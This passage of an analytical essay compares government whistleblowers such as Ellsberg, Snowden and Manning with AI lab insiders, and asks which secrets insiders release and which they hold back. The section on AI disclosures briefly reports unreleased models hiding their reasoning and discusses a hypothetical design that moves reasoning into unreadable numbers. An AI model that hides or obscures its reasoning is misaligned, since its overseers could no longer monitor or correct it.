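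Thoelecke argues that the heavy risks of leaking deter frivolous claims and that public-interest disclosure brings little money, so the people who still come forward are likely to have something worth hearing. This is reasonable evidence against greed, but only when the discloser expects no comparable reward, since many of the spies in Herbig's study risked decades in prison for money.

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the risk depends on circumstances. Suppose an official who leaks a classified document would serve five years if convicted, and each year in prison would cost $300,000 in lost pay and lost freedom. Suppose also that the chance of prison is 0.3% if the official stays anonymous, the upper limit of Pozen's estimate for indictments, and 80% if the official goes public. By comparison, suppose a researcher who, like Kokotajlo, refuses to sign away the right to criticise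 a lab has $2 million of vested equity at risk and a 50% chance that the company takes it.

| | Chance of penalty | Penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous official | 0.3% | Five years in prison | $4,500 |
| Named official | 80% | Five years in prison | $1.2 million |
| Lab researcher | 50% | $2 million in equity | $1 million |

On these assumptions, the named official and the researcher risk similar amounts, while the anonymous official risks less than 0.5% as much as either. The ranking is sensitive to these assumptions. If a year in prison is valued at less than $250,000, the researcher risks more than the named official, and at $1 million a year the named official's expected loss rises to $4 million. Many people would refuse to put any dollar value on prison, which also separates them from their children and leaves them with a criminal record. Losing $2 million also matters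 much more to someone whose savings are nearly all in company shares than to a colleague with $20 million elsewhere.

The calculation would be the same for a leaker who acted from conscience, spite or loyalty to another country, but it can test a financial explanation. A $50,000 payment would not explain the named official's choice, but the expectation of a $2 million book deal might.

People can accept very high risks out of grievance, ideology, or mistaken beliefs like those of the atomic spy Theodore Hall. Others misjudge the danger. Teixeira may have thought that a private chat group was safe, so his 15-year sentence is weak evidence of what he was willing to sacrifice. The evidence of motive is the punishment a person expected at the time, which can be far lighter or heavier than the one they received.

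High risks also deter sincere people. Employers or others retaliated in more than half of Beri and Baker's cases, and an employee with children, a mortgage or a work visa may stay silent out of prudence. Those who do speak will be more likely than those who stay silent to have savings, unusual courage or a poor sense of the risk.

Low risk is therefore not a sign of insincerity. An employee who reports a danger to California's attorney general under SB 53 risks less than one who made the same report in 2025, but could be acting for the same reason. Risk is better evidence of motive when the discloser turned down a safer way to get what a selfish person would have wanted. An official who only wants to hurt a rival can usually do it anonymously, and a researcher who only wants attention can post a frightening opinion without disclosing anything confidential.

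## Do people keep secrets better when they think the secrecy is legitimate?

Anonymous leakers of state secrets run little risk of prison, yet most people with security clearances seem not to leak. Something besides fear of prosecution probably holds them back. One possible reason is perceived legitimacy, an insider's belief that a secrecy rule serves a proper purpose and that the right people made it in the right way and apply it fairly.

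The hypothesis is that insiders who consider a secrecy rule legitimate will break it less often than insiders who don't, even when both groups have the same access to secrets, the same press contacts and the same risk of getting caught. Employees at an AI lab might accept that model weights should stay secret but object to a ban on discussing embarrassing test results because they doubt its purpose. They might also resent a restriction that a manager announces only after someone has broken it, or a policy that executives ignore when they brief journalists.

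If people keep secrets better when they think the secrecy is legitimate, the people who write secrecy rules share the blame for some leaks. That would not show that the leakers acted from conscience, because someone who no longer respects a rule may also break it out of carelessness or for money.

### Justice Stewart and overclassification

Justice Potter Stewart thought the government could best preserve secrecy by disclosing as much as possible, so that people would believe it when it said something had to stay hidden. He made this argument in a separate opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, explaining his vote in June 1971 to let newspapers go on publishing the Pentagon Papers. He accepted that diplomacy and defence require secrecy. But he also reasoned that Congress and the courts do little to check a president's power over defence and foreign policy, so an informed public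 may be the only effective restraint. He left it to the executive branch to protect its own secrets, but advised it to have fewer of them. He warned that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because cynical or careless people disregard the system and others manipulate it to protect or promote themselves.

Stewart presented this as practical wisdom and cited no evidence for it. The people he expected to abuse an overgrown secrecy system resemble Jack Teixeira, or the officials in Hess's list who leak to feel important, more than they resemble conscientious leakers like Ellsberg.

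Later critics have estimated how much the government overclassifies. J. William Leonard, then head of the office that oversees classification, testified in 2004 that half of all classified information was overclassified, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three quarters of the classified material he reviewed for it should never have been classified. Both figures are rough, but both men had seen a great deal of classified material. The institute adds that agencies rarely punish officials for classifying too much, and that classification can shield a controversial decision from scrutiny.

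Insiders can also see the government applying its secrecy rules unevenly. Officials planted anonymous stories about drone strikes, but a court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter classified documents about them.

Overclassification could increase leaks even if nobody cared about legitimacy. If an agency doubles its number of secrets and each is as likely to leak as before, leaks will double even though employees' beliefs haven't changed. To support Stewart's argument, researchers would have to show that each secret becomes more likely to leak as overclassification grows. That would require a reliable count of leaks, which nobody has.

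Critics of overclassification also tend to combine the objection that too much is classified with objections to what the secrecy hides. A soldier defied orders by supplying photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, and officials who doubted that the CIA's secret prisons were lawful or moral told the *Washington Post* about them. These people objected to what was being hidden. They may have thought the classification system was generally reasonable and broken its rules anyway, because they thought keeping quiet would be worse.

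### Obeying rules when nobody is watching

Tom Tyler, a psychologist, and Steven Blader, a management scholar, tested a more general version of the hypothesis in two studies published in 2005. They asked whether employees follow rules mainly because they expect to be caught and punished for breaking them, or because they think their bosses share their moral values and have the right to make the rules.

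Blader and Tyler describe the work in an article for NYU Stern, a business school. In the first study, 540 employees of a multinational bank reported in confidential questionnaires how often they followed company policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they broke the rules. The second study covered a large sample of American employees in many industries. Because people may rate themselves too favorably, Blader and Tyler also asked supervisors to rate many of the employees.

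Employees who saw authority at work as legitimate reported following the rules more and breaking them less. In the second study, those who expected to be caught also behaved better. By the employees' own account, monitoring and sanctions mattered more than values for everyday compliance, but values mattered more for following rules when nobody was watching and for not breaking them. The finding about unobserved behaviour is the most relevant to leaks, because people who talk to reporters usually hope nobody will find out.

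In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, Tyler (2005) cites an estimate that incentives account for only about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. He argues that employees see rules as legitimate mainly when managers make decisions through fair procedures, though he notes that not every study supports this.

Blader and Tyler's measure of legitimacy may make its link with obedience look stronger than it is. The measure included the statement "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Anyone who agrees with that will probably also report obeying their supervisor, whatever they think of a particular rule's purpose. The studies also concerned ordinary workplace rules, and someone who follows the expenses policy out of respect for the company might still tell a reporter about a dangerous product.

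### Trade secrets at high-tech companies

Fewer studies dealt directly with secrets. In *Should I Keep a Secret?*, Hannah (2005) surveyed and interviewed 111 employees of two high-tech organisations about how strongly they felt obliged to protect trade secrets. Employees who knew more about the rules restricting access to the secrets felt less obliged, while those who knew more about the rules for handling them felt more obliged. Both relationships depended on how much employees thought the company enforced the rules.

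Employees may take a locked door as a sign of the company's distrust and handling instructions as a sign of its trust, which would fit the legitimacy hypothesis. But people who are shut out may instead feel that protecting the secret is someone else's job. Hannah also measured a sense of duty, which people may not act on.

Hannah and Robertson (2015), in *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, found that staff at two high-tech organisations often broke or bent confidentiality rules because following them made it harder to work well. According to the Beedie School of Business's summary of the research, *The hazards of Confidential Information rules in the workplace* (2015), the rules slowed people down, disrupted their networks of contacts, or kept them from doing the job they identified with. Employees responded by taking shortcuts, helping each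 other get round the rules, or sharing part of the information with outsiders.

An employee can do all of this without doubting the company's right to its secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says he shared his safety document to get comments on it, seems to have been trying to get work done more than protesting against secrecy. Still, Hannah and Robertson advise companies to explain the reasons for their confidentiality rules, which would make little sense if employees' opinions of the rules didn't matter.

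People may also disagree about whether something is a secret at all. Hannah (2007) interviewed employees about how people treat a former employer's secrets when they change jobs, and concluded that they first decide whether the information really is the former employer's secret. Feldman's *The Behavioral Foundations of Trade Secrets*, which drew on a non-random sample of 260 high-tech employees in Silicon Valley, found that whether a departing employee had downloaded the information affected almost every attitude to trade-secret law it measured. An engineer might therefore refuse to copy a file but happily describe a failed experiment from memory, without feeling that they had broken any rule.

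Franklin (2017), in *The Disclosure of Organizational Secrets by Employees*, asked students and working adults whether they would reveal valuable company secrets in hypothetical situations. Their intentions depended partly on how important being moral was to their self-image, and partly on whether they defined themselves in opposition to the organisation. Such opposition could lead to either protest or revenge, so a leaker's loss of faith in their employer is weak evidence of which of the two motivated the leak.

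### Fairness against loyalty

Research on whistleblowing suggests another reason people break confidences. Reporting a colleague can be fair to the people the colleague harmed but disloyal to the group. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies with online workers on how people resolve this conflict.

In a study of 83 people, those who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report offences ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to murder. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in their answers. In two experiments, with 142 and 151 people, participants wrote essays arguing either that fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse. Those who argued for fairness were then more willing to report offenders, by 0.47 and 0.36 standard deviations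 respectively, which is half a point or less on the seven-point scale. The effect was largest when the offender was a friend or relative.

Another 135 people recalled a time when they either reported someone or kept quiet. Fairness was a reason in 72% of the accounts of reporting and 5% of the accounts of silence, although people may remember their reasons as nobler than they were.

Only the last experiment measured behavior. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw sloppy work that they thought another worker had done. The fairness group was 0.37 standard deviations more willing to report that worker and recommend a ban from future studies. But participants lost nothing by reporting and broke no confidence. In a newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues themselves warned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak.

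A much larger study, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019), analysed a 2010 government survey of federal employees. The survey went to 71,970 people, of whom 42,020 (58%) replied. Of those, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous year. The study compared the 1,764 who had reported it, either to someone with authority to act or to an outside group, with the 1,312 who had told nobody.

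Concern for people outside the organisation was the strongest predictor of reporting. Each extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds of having reported by 32%, which would raise the share who reported from the average of about 57% to 64%. Each extra point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, lowered the odds by 12%.

Employees who thought their organisation was fair were slightly more likely to report wrongdoing, and those who reported it were more likely to use only internal channels. Each extra point on the fairness rating raised the odds of reporting only internally by 17%, which would move the share who did so from about 80% to 82%. Education about whistleblowers' rights had a similar effect. An employer that treats people fairly may therefore get more complaints, with a slightly smaller share of them going outside the organisation.

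That is the best evidence here for something like the legitimacy hypothesis, but it is indirect. The fairness questions were about topics like hiring and discrimination, not secrecy. Only 87 people reported solely to outside channels, which included unions, the police and Congress as well as the press. About 60% of the wrongdoing was waste, and just 4% was a danger to public health or safety. Respondents also knew the survey was about whistleblowing, so some may have described their values in a way that justified what they had done.

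### Fear, opportunity and friends

In the federal survey, employees who worried about reprisals said they would be less likely to report wrongdoing, but among those who had seen wrongdoing, fear did not predict who had reported it. However, people answered after the event, and those who had reported without suffering for it may have become less afraid. Fear probably has more effect on reporting when the penalty is prison.

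For most of the twentieth century, officials had little reason to fear being convicted for leaking to the press. The Knight First Amendment Institute counts only one person convicted under the Espionage Act for doing so in that century. When enforcement is so weak, an official can leak without having any view about whether the secrecy is legitimate. Stricter enforcement might deter such people, but Tyler argues that surveillance also makes employees feel distrusted and weakens their commitment. OpenAI's reported use of a custom ChatGPT to trace leaks could both deter leakers and weaken employees' commitment.

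People need an opportunity to leak, but opportunity alone explains little about who does. Teixeira and Snowden had unusually wide access to classified systems, but so did many colleagues who leaked nothing.

Social ties are a stronger rival explanation. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) used the same federal survey and a separate experiment with hypothetical cases. They found that people in close-knit groups were less likely to report a fellow member but more likely to report an outsider, perhaps because they expected their friends to back them. If AI labs work the same way, members of a close-knit safety team might protect each other but feel confident enough to challenge executives.

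Friends outside the organisation also affect whether insiders leak. Knowing a reporter, as Ellsberg did, makes leaking easier even if the insider's opinion of the rules never changes. But people who spend time with critics of secrecy may also come to agree with them, so it is hard to tell whether insiders leak because they have the contacts or because they no longer think the rules are legitimate.

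Loyalty can also motivate disclosure. According to van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), whistleblowers often have to choose between different loyalties, not just between loyalty and fairness. An AI researcher who feels more loyal to the public than to the company could break a confidentiality rule without thinking of it as a betrayal.

### Intention, duty and action

The studies measured very different things, and only some of them were about secrets.

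| Study | People | What it measured | About secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler and Blader | 540 bank employees and a national sample | Reported rule-following; some supervisors' ratings | No |
| Hannah, 2005 | 111 high-tech employees | Felt duty | Yes |
| Hannah and Robertson | Staff at two high-tech organisations | Breaking and bending rules | Yes |
| Feldman | 260 high-tech employees | Judgements about obeying the law | Yes |
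| Franklin | Students and working adults | Intention to disclose | Yes |
| Waytz and colleagues | 83 to 157 people per study | Intention, memories and one online report | No |
| Dungan and colleagues | 42,020 federal employees; 150 online workers | Intention and reported past behaviour | No |
| Bergemann and Aven | The same federal survey; online respondents | Intention and reported past behaviour | No |

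Hannah and Robertson came closest to measuring actual disclosure, and they emphasised inconvenience as the cause. None of these studies directly tested whether people who doubt a secrecy rule leak more than colleagues who accept it. The hypothesis is plausible, and the related findings are mostly consistent with it, but the measured effects are modest.

The studies also looked at people in ordinary jobs, not at frontier AI labs. A good test at those labs would ask staff anonymously what they thought of each secrecy rule and whether they had broken it. It would also record their access, their outside contacts and their fear of getting caught.

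Asking about each rule separately would help show whether distrust of one rule spreads to others. Stewart's argument implies that it does, in which case OpenAI's exit agreements could have weakened respect for all its secrecy rules, including those protecting model weights. But some insiders may be more selective, as Aschenbrenner was when he called for tighter security yet shared his ideas about safety.

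## Which secrets do insiders release, and which do they hold back?

If insiders judge secrets by their legitimacy, we would expect them to release what they think is wrongly hidden and protect what they think is rightly hidden. What they hold back is the better test, because almost anyone who leaks a document will say the public ought to see it. Someone who could easily have released a secret and chose not to has shown respect for at least some of the secrecy.

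### Ellsberg's two sets of papers

Ellsberg kept four of the 47 volumes of the Pentagon Papers from the newspapers. Those four covered secret attempts to open peace talks with North Vietnam between 1964 and 1968. According to the commentary in the National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*, he feared that publishing them would give the Nixon administration an excuse to halt the negotiations then under way. In *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan*, he mentions giving Senator Fulbright a complete set, so he may have trusted Congress with more than he gave the press.

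The government also thought the diplomatic volumes were dangerous. In a secret brief to the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold listed eleven items whose release he said would cause irreparable damage, and he put those volumes first. Ellsberg had already held them back, but officials said they didn't know exactly what had leaked, so the courts assumed that everything had. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, thinks the rest of the list was weak too. It points out that the government soon published in full some of the war plans that Griswold said had to stay secret.

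Prados (2011) notes in *Complete Pentagon Papers at Last!* that in 2002 the government finished declassifying the four volumes Ellsberg had held back, yet it kept the 43 he had leaked officially secret until 2011.

Ellsberg had other reasons for cutting material. He and his wife trimmed off the "top secret" stamps because they were afraid a copy shop would call the police. He also asked the *Washington Post* not to print the times and message numbers of diplomatic cables, after critics said these details could help foreign governments break American codes. Ellsberg writes that he was sure this was untrue but doubted the government would admit it in court, so the cut protected him and the newspaper more than the codes.

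He released so much because he thought the pattern of deceit over two decades mattered more than any single page. In the same week he told *Newsweek* that every word of the study should be published in some fashion and that publishing it could do no harm. This is hard to reconcile with his decision to hold back four volumes, unless he meant that they could come out later.

In 1969 Ellsberg also copied notes and documents from his work on nuclear policy, and he intended to release them as well, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). They included plans for general nuclear war that he had drafted for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Undark reports that he made a "tactical judgment" to release the Vietnam papers first because that war was still going on. While he awaited trial, his brother hid the nuclear papers in a compost heap and then at a dump, where a tropical storm carried them off.

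Ellsberg therefore meant to release the nuclear papers later rather than keep them secret. Many people would consider nuclear war plans the clearest example of a legitimate secret, but Ellsberg thought the public had to know about them to stop the arms race. This fits the hypothesis, which concerns what the insider believes. It also means that an insider can be sincere in choosing what to release and still alarm nearly everyone else. We cannot know what he would have cut from those papers before publishing them.

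### Snowden's archive

Snowden said he had evaluated every document he disclosed, as Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras reported in *Edward Snowden* (2013). He said he did not want to hurt people, so he held back other documents that would have made a big impact. He also said he let journalists he trusted decide what to publish.

He also described an earlier decision not to leak. He first considered exposing secrets while working for the CIA in Geneva, but most of the agency's secrets were about people, and he didn't want to endanger anyone. He also hoped that Barack Obama, who had just been elected president, would bring reform. At the NSA, the secrets he objected to were about systems for collecting communications, and by then he had given up on Obama. If the story is true, it supports the hypothesis well, because the same man treated two kinds of secret differently. But he told it only after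 he had leaked, and the House Intelligence Committee found no record of his raising legal or moral concerns at the CIA.

The committee objects mainly to how much he took and what it contained. It says most of the material concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes. A Defense Department review identified 13 high-risk issues arising from the documents, eight of which involved military capabilities. The committee warned that American troops would be in greater danger if Russia or China had the files.

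Snowden claimed to have evaluated every document he disclosed, which may be far fewer than he removed. It is hard to believe that he evaluated everything he removed if the committee's figure of 1.5 million documents is right, though Gellman disputes it. Snowden began downloading in bulk on 12 July 2012 and flew to Hong Kong on 20 May 2013, about 45 weeks later. If he had spent 40 hours a week doing nothing else, at one minute per document, he could have looked at about 108,000, or 7% of the committee's total. The committee's summary treats removing documents and disclosing them as much the same when it says that he "handed over secrets that protect American troops overseas".

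The journalists kept many secrets out of the newspapers, but Snowden had already disclosed them to the journalists, so their choices don't show whether he was selective himself. A source who gives a reporter a large archive is trusting someone else to judge which parts should stay secret.

Part of the argument over proportions is about legitimacy. Snowden objected to surveillance of people all over the world, so he could regard an operation against foreigners as an abuse, while the committee could regard it as ordinary intelligence work. Gellman, writing for The Century Foundation, asks whether the NSA's secret access to the links between technology companies' data centres really had nothing to do with privacy. The answer determines which side of the committee's line documents about such a programme fall on.

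### Manning's databases

Snowden said he differed from Manning because he had checked his documents individually. Manning's own account makes her look less indiscriminate than that implies. *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (Manning, 2013), which she read at her court-martial, describes the first large set of files she leaked, two databases of reports from Iraq and Afghanistan on incidents such as roadside bombs and exchanges of fire. She believed the reports usually stopped being sensitive within 48 to 72 hours, once the news was public or the unit had moved on. As she understood it, they stayed classified only because the military kept them in a classified system.

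That is a judgement about legitimacy, although she made it about a whole category of documents. *Bradley Manning's statement taking responsibility for releasing documents to WikiLeaks* (a second transcript, titled with her former name) quotes the note she attached for WikiLeaks. She wrote that the data had already been "sanitized of any source identifying information" and suggested waiting 90 to 100 days to work out how to release so much material and protect its source. The note is better evidence than the rest of the statement because she wrote it in 2010, before anyone had accused her. But nobody could have checked so many reports by hand in the few weeks between copying and sending them.

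Manning also chose some items individually. She sent WikiLeaks a two-page cable about Iceland's financial dispute with Britain and the Netherlands because she thought the larger countries were bullying Iceland. She sent a video of an American helicopter crew killing people in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees, after reading that the military had not given Reuters a copy. Her later bulk release of diplomatic cables is much harder to explain as a judgement about particular secrets, because the cables covered so many countries and subjects.

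### What AI insiders have disclosed

Known disclosures from AI companies fall into four groups by content, and most that look like acts of conscience are in the first two.

The largest group of released secrets concerns company conduct. It includes OpenAI's exit agreements, the computing power that Jan Leike said his team never got, cuts to safety testing, and Meta's policy on chatbots and children. According to AIWI, people familiar with the tests said testing time mattered because testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month evaluation. The publication of Meta's policy led 44 state attorneys general to write to AI companies. An insider can reveal all of this without explaining how to build a model.

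A second group of disclosures concerns model behaviour. The workers who said that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material described what the model did, not how xAI had trained it. The unnamed sources who told Axios that unreleased models hid their reasoning also described behaviour. AIWI's named cases include Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee who warned regulators and the Senate that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. Users could have discovered that for themselves, so it was hardly a secret, but only insiders can report how an unreleased model behaves.

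Technical methods make up a much smaller group. The source for the main example, the article about OpenAI's Astra model, is unknown. Linwei Ding took Google's chip and data-centre designs for his own business. The last group is model weights, which have leaked at least twice, from Meta and from Mistral. Nobody has publicly said they leaked either set out of conscience.

There is no well-known case of an insider releasing model weights or a training method and citing conscience as the reason. AIWI's summaries of its 22 named and anonymous cases describe no such release, and there was none among the resignations, open letters and dismissals at OpenAI and Anthropic. But AIWI was looking for safety concerns rather than leaked technology, so a systematic search might find an example. A company could also have handled one privately.

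### When the method is the danger

A technical method is hard to classify when it is also the safety problem. Suppose a company finds that its model performs better if it does less of its reasoning in words and more in strings of numbers that people can't read. An employee who wanted to warn the public could choose among four levels of detail:

1. AI models' reasoning is becoming harder to follow.
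2. A particular company has adopted a design that makes this worse.
3. The design works in a certain way and improves performance.
4. These are the instructions for training a model with it.

The first statement reveals almost nothing, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said something similar in public. The fourth would mainly help competitors. The statements in between are harder, because outside researchers need to know roughly how the design works to judge the danger, but the same description would show rivals that it is worth copying. Even the second statement helps rivals, because a leading company's decision to adopt a risky design suggests that it works.

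Publishing an AI training method to warn people about it could spread the danger, because the original company can still use the method and others may adopt it. By contrast, when Snowden exposed ways in which the NSA intercepted data, companies could respond by encrypting it, which made those methods less useful.

That would explain why Korbak and colleagues say the Astra article undermined their work on limits across companies, since a company that learns its rival is already using such a design has less reason to hold back. In their own letter, the three stay close to the first level. They warn that monitorability is getting worse and refer only to "supposed" new designs, without confirming that any exist. They may have wanted to protect the technique or to avoid a lawsuit, and the letter is consistent with both.

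Withholding the method also has a drawback, because the technical details may be the only proof. AT&T argued that its technician Mark Klein's evidence about NSA surveillance revealed trade secrets, and persuaded a court to seal it. According to EFF, this made it easier for the government to dismiss Klein as a low-ranking technician who didn't know what he was talking about. A researcher who warned about an AI design but could not describe it would be easier to dismiss for the same reason.

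Showing the details in confidence to an outside evaluator such as METR would let it check the warning without revealing them to every competitor. But companies can't agree to avoid a design unless they describe it well enough to recognise it, so even the agreement Balesni was working towards would still require sharing some technical knowledge.

### Other reasons for holding back

The table compares what people released with what they kept back. Most of the reasons come from the disclosers themselves.

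| Case | Released | Held back | Stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg, Vietnam | 43 volumes on the war | Four volumes on peace talks | Nixon might use them as an excuse to halt negotiations |
| Ellsberg, nuclear policy | Nothing before the storm | Notes and war plans | Vietnam was more urgent |
| Snowden | NSA archives, to journalists | Documents that could hurt people | He wanted transparency, not harm |
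| Manning | War reports, a video and cables | Details identifying sources, by her account | None in her note |
| Right-to-warn signatories | General warnings | Confidential details | Confidentiality agreements |
| Saunders | That engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | How to do it | None known |
| Balesni | A proposal on monitorability | Sensitive details | Company norms |
| Source of the Astra article | A new technique | Unknown | Unknown |

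Insiders can release only what they have access to. The workers who labelled data for Grok saw users' requests and the model's answers, but they probably had no access to its weights. Limited access is a weaker explanation at OpenAI, where Saunders said that he and hundreds of other engineers could have stolen the most advanced models, though none of them is known to have done so as a protest.

Insiders also have a legal reason for restraint. Copying a model could lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge, while a resignation letter that reveals no secrets usually won't. The right-to-warn signatories said that confidentiality agreements restricted them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* accepted this as one possible reason their charges seemed thin. It noted that Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's one specific complaint, about Bing. The signatories may also have had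 nothing more serious to report.

Legal risk explains less about Ellsberg's choice to hold back the four diplomatic volumes. He already expected to go to prison for leaking the other 43, and four more would have added little to that risk. Newspapers were competing for the material and would probably have welcomed the diplomatic volumes too. His stated reason is therefore more convincing than a similar explanation from someone with a job or a fortune to protect.

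Insiders' choices also depend on what an outlet can use. A newspaper can print a contract or quote a chatbot policy, but it can't do much with a huge file of numbers. Manning could send whole databases through the WikiLeaks website. Without such an outlet, she might have had to choose a few reports that a journalist could check.

Model weights would also be very weak evidence for most complaints. An employee who wants to show that managers cut safety testing from months to days needs emails or a schedule. Even someone with no respect for trade secrets would have no reason to release the weights. Their lack of value as evidence may explain their absence from conscience-driven disclosures better than insiders' beliefs about which secrets are legitimate.

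Fear of helping rivals or hostile states is harder to separate from the hypothesis that leaks are acts of conscience. An insider who withholds a method because criminals or a foreign army might use it has accepted a legitimate reason for secrecy, while one who withholds it because a leak would lower the value of their shares is protecting their own money. Many AI researchers own equity in the companies they criticise, so both reasons can apply to the same person.

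The four volumes Ellsberg withheld are still the best evidence for the hypothesis, because he could have released them at little extra risk. No AI case is as clear. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, but he was still an employee following company norms, so we can't tell what he would have withheld if he had been free to choose.

### More secrecy about methods, more openness about risks

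Some AI insiders want companies to guard their technology more closely but tell the public more about its dangers. Aschenbrenner is the clearest example. He asked for tighter security but shared his own ideas about safety. He published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* on the day the right-to-warn letter appeared, and Platformer found it a more complete account of the problem than the letter. OpenAI had already fired him, so he had less reason to fear the company than the signatories did, but he kept arguing for tighter security.

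The right-to-warn signatories also accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. They can consistently ask for both openness and secrecy if the danger comes from the technology itself. A person who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has a reason to tell the public about that capability and an equally good reason to restrict access to the model. Snowden's complaint was different, because he thought the surveillance programmes were wrong regardless of who knew about them, and exposing them could help end them.

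People who think that powerful AI should belong to everyone may see keeping the weights secret as the main abuse. The hypothesis predicts that they would be more willing than Aschenbrenner to release them.

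## Do the moral tests for government whistleblowing fit AI labs?

An insider who sincerely thinks a secret is illegitimate can still be wrong to release it. Philosophers and political theorists have set out conditions for breaking state secrecy, mostly with Snowden in mind. The conditions on procedure, such as trying internal channels and limiting harm, suit AI labs fairly well. The conditions on what a leak may reveal fit less well, because most require evidence of an abuse, while AI insiders often warn of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

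### Why breaking state secrecy needs a justification

Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, gives three reasons why leaking classified documents to the public is wrong unless something outweighs those reasons. Officials promise to keep the secrets, their jobs require it, and a leaker takes a decision away from the people whom voters chose to make it. Boot borrows Kant's argument that if everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise and the practice would collapse. Boot accepts that nobody has to keep a promise to kill a child, but a promise to protect classified files doesn't normally commit anyone to an atrocity.

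Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, doubts that breaking a promise of secrecy explains much of what is wrong with leaking. Snowden swore an oath to defend the Constitution, not to keep secrets, and how strongly a promise binds depends partly on its content. Delmas thinks the main wrong is "political vigilantism", which means crossing the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. Unlike a traitor, who tries to weaken the state's ability to protect itself, a whistleblower disputes how officials use that ability.

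Citizens of a democracy have a duty to respect these boundaries because they set them together, but under a dictatorship the duty is weak or absent. Delmas's example is the artist Ai Weiwei, who published a list of the children killed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake after the Chinese government failed to record the casualties.

Delmas thinks a leak can be justified even in a democracy, on three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The whistleblower should try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. They should also limit the harm by editing the documents and choosing the recipients carefully. Boot, who later wrote *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019), defends similar conditions but puts more weight on grave government wrongdoing.

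### Openness and punishment

Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that leaks are the only credible check on the president's secrecy, so the public must tolerate them but treat them sceptically. Aftergood's review of the book (2014) lists Sagar's five conditions for a justified leak. Leakers must reveal an abuse of public authority, have clear and convincing evidence of it, avoid a disproportionate threat to public safety, disclose as little as possible and act publicly. Sagar drops the last condition when the leak reveals gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because fear of retaliation would otherwise keep well-meaning officials quiet.

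In *Live and Let Leak* (2014), the journalist Jack Shafer called Sagar's recommendations too impractical and restrictive. Aftergood thought Snowden had met most of the conditions, though people still dispute whether he endangered the public and whether he took more than he needed.

In *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, Scheuerman (2014) places Snowden in the tradition of Gandhi and Martin Luther King. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's definition of civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Snowden broke secrecy rules to protest against mass surveillance, much as civil-rights protesters broke trespass laws to protest against racial injustice. Scheuerman also argues that Snowden acted as a last resort, after Congress, the courts and President Obama had failed to rein in the NSA.

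But unlike King, who went to jail, Snowden fled to Moscow. T. S. Ellis, the judge in a 2009 leak case, said he had no problem with leakers who came forward and accepted the consequences. Aftergood thinks Snowden's flight was arguably a deeper breach of faith than breaking his non-disclosure agreement. Scheuerman replies that accepting punishment shows respect for the law only when the trial would be fair, and he thinks a trial under the Espionage Act would not be, because the law is too vague and its penalties are too harsh.

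Brownlee (2016), in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, thinks that Snowden acted rightly but that he does not fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, because he gave the authorities no warning and avoided trial. She prefers a broader definition that covers any restrained and conscientious breach of law that communicates opposition and a desire for lasting change. *Charting Dissent*, a book chapter, treats whistleblowing as a kind of dissent separate from civil disobedience.

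The label fits AI lab leaks even less well, because a researcher who describes a model to a reporter usually breaks a contract rather than a criminal law and may never face a trial.

In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, Walzer (2018) is more suspicious of whistleblowers. He describes whistleblowing as "moral risk-taking" that other citizens can judge only afterwards. A whistleblower usually decides alone, without the analysts and advisers who help officials, so Walzer wants to know whether she is a "good worrier" or is acting on a fixed ideology. He thinks she should try to persuade a superior first, act under her own name, and give secrets only to people she can reasonably trust to use them for her purpose. He criticises Snowden for sharing information with the *South China Morning Post*, and Manning for choosing WikiLeaks. He would punish most people who reveal state secrets, though less severely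 when the conduct they exposed was worse.

### How much conscience counts

Walzer does not accept conscience as a defence. He argues that a private conviction may justify refusing to serve in the army, but not a decision that affects large numbers of other people. Delmas thinks motives show whether someone is a patriot, not whether they acted rightly, since two people can do the same thing for opposite reasons.

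Boot tolerates mixed motives, so an official who resents missing a promotion can still be justified in exposing a crime. But Boot requires leakers to believe the disclosure serves the public. Someone who posts secrets to impress friends and happens to expose an abuse would get no credit for it. Jack Teixeira would probably fail this test, even if one of his documents had revealed a crime.

Sagar sets no condition about motive, but he worries that anonymity makes it hard for the public to tell when a leak serves a partisan purpose. Scheuerman gives conscience the largest role, because he holds that an act must be conscientious to count as civil disobedience. He treats Snowden's decision to give up a comfortable life in Hawaii as evidence of moral seriousness.

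Showing that an AI insider acted from conscience would therefore meet one of Scheuerman's requirements and do little to satisfy Sagar, Delmas or Walzer.

### Two tests made for companies

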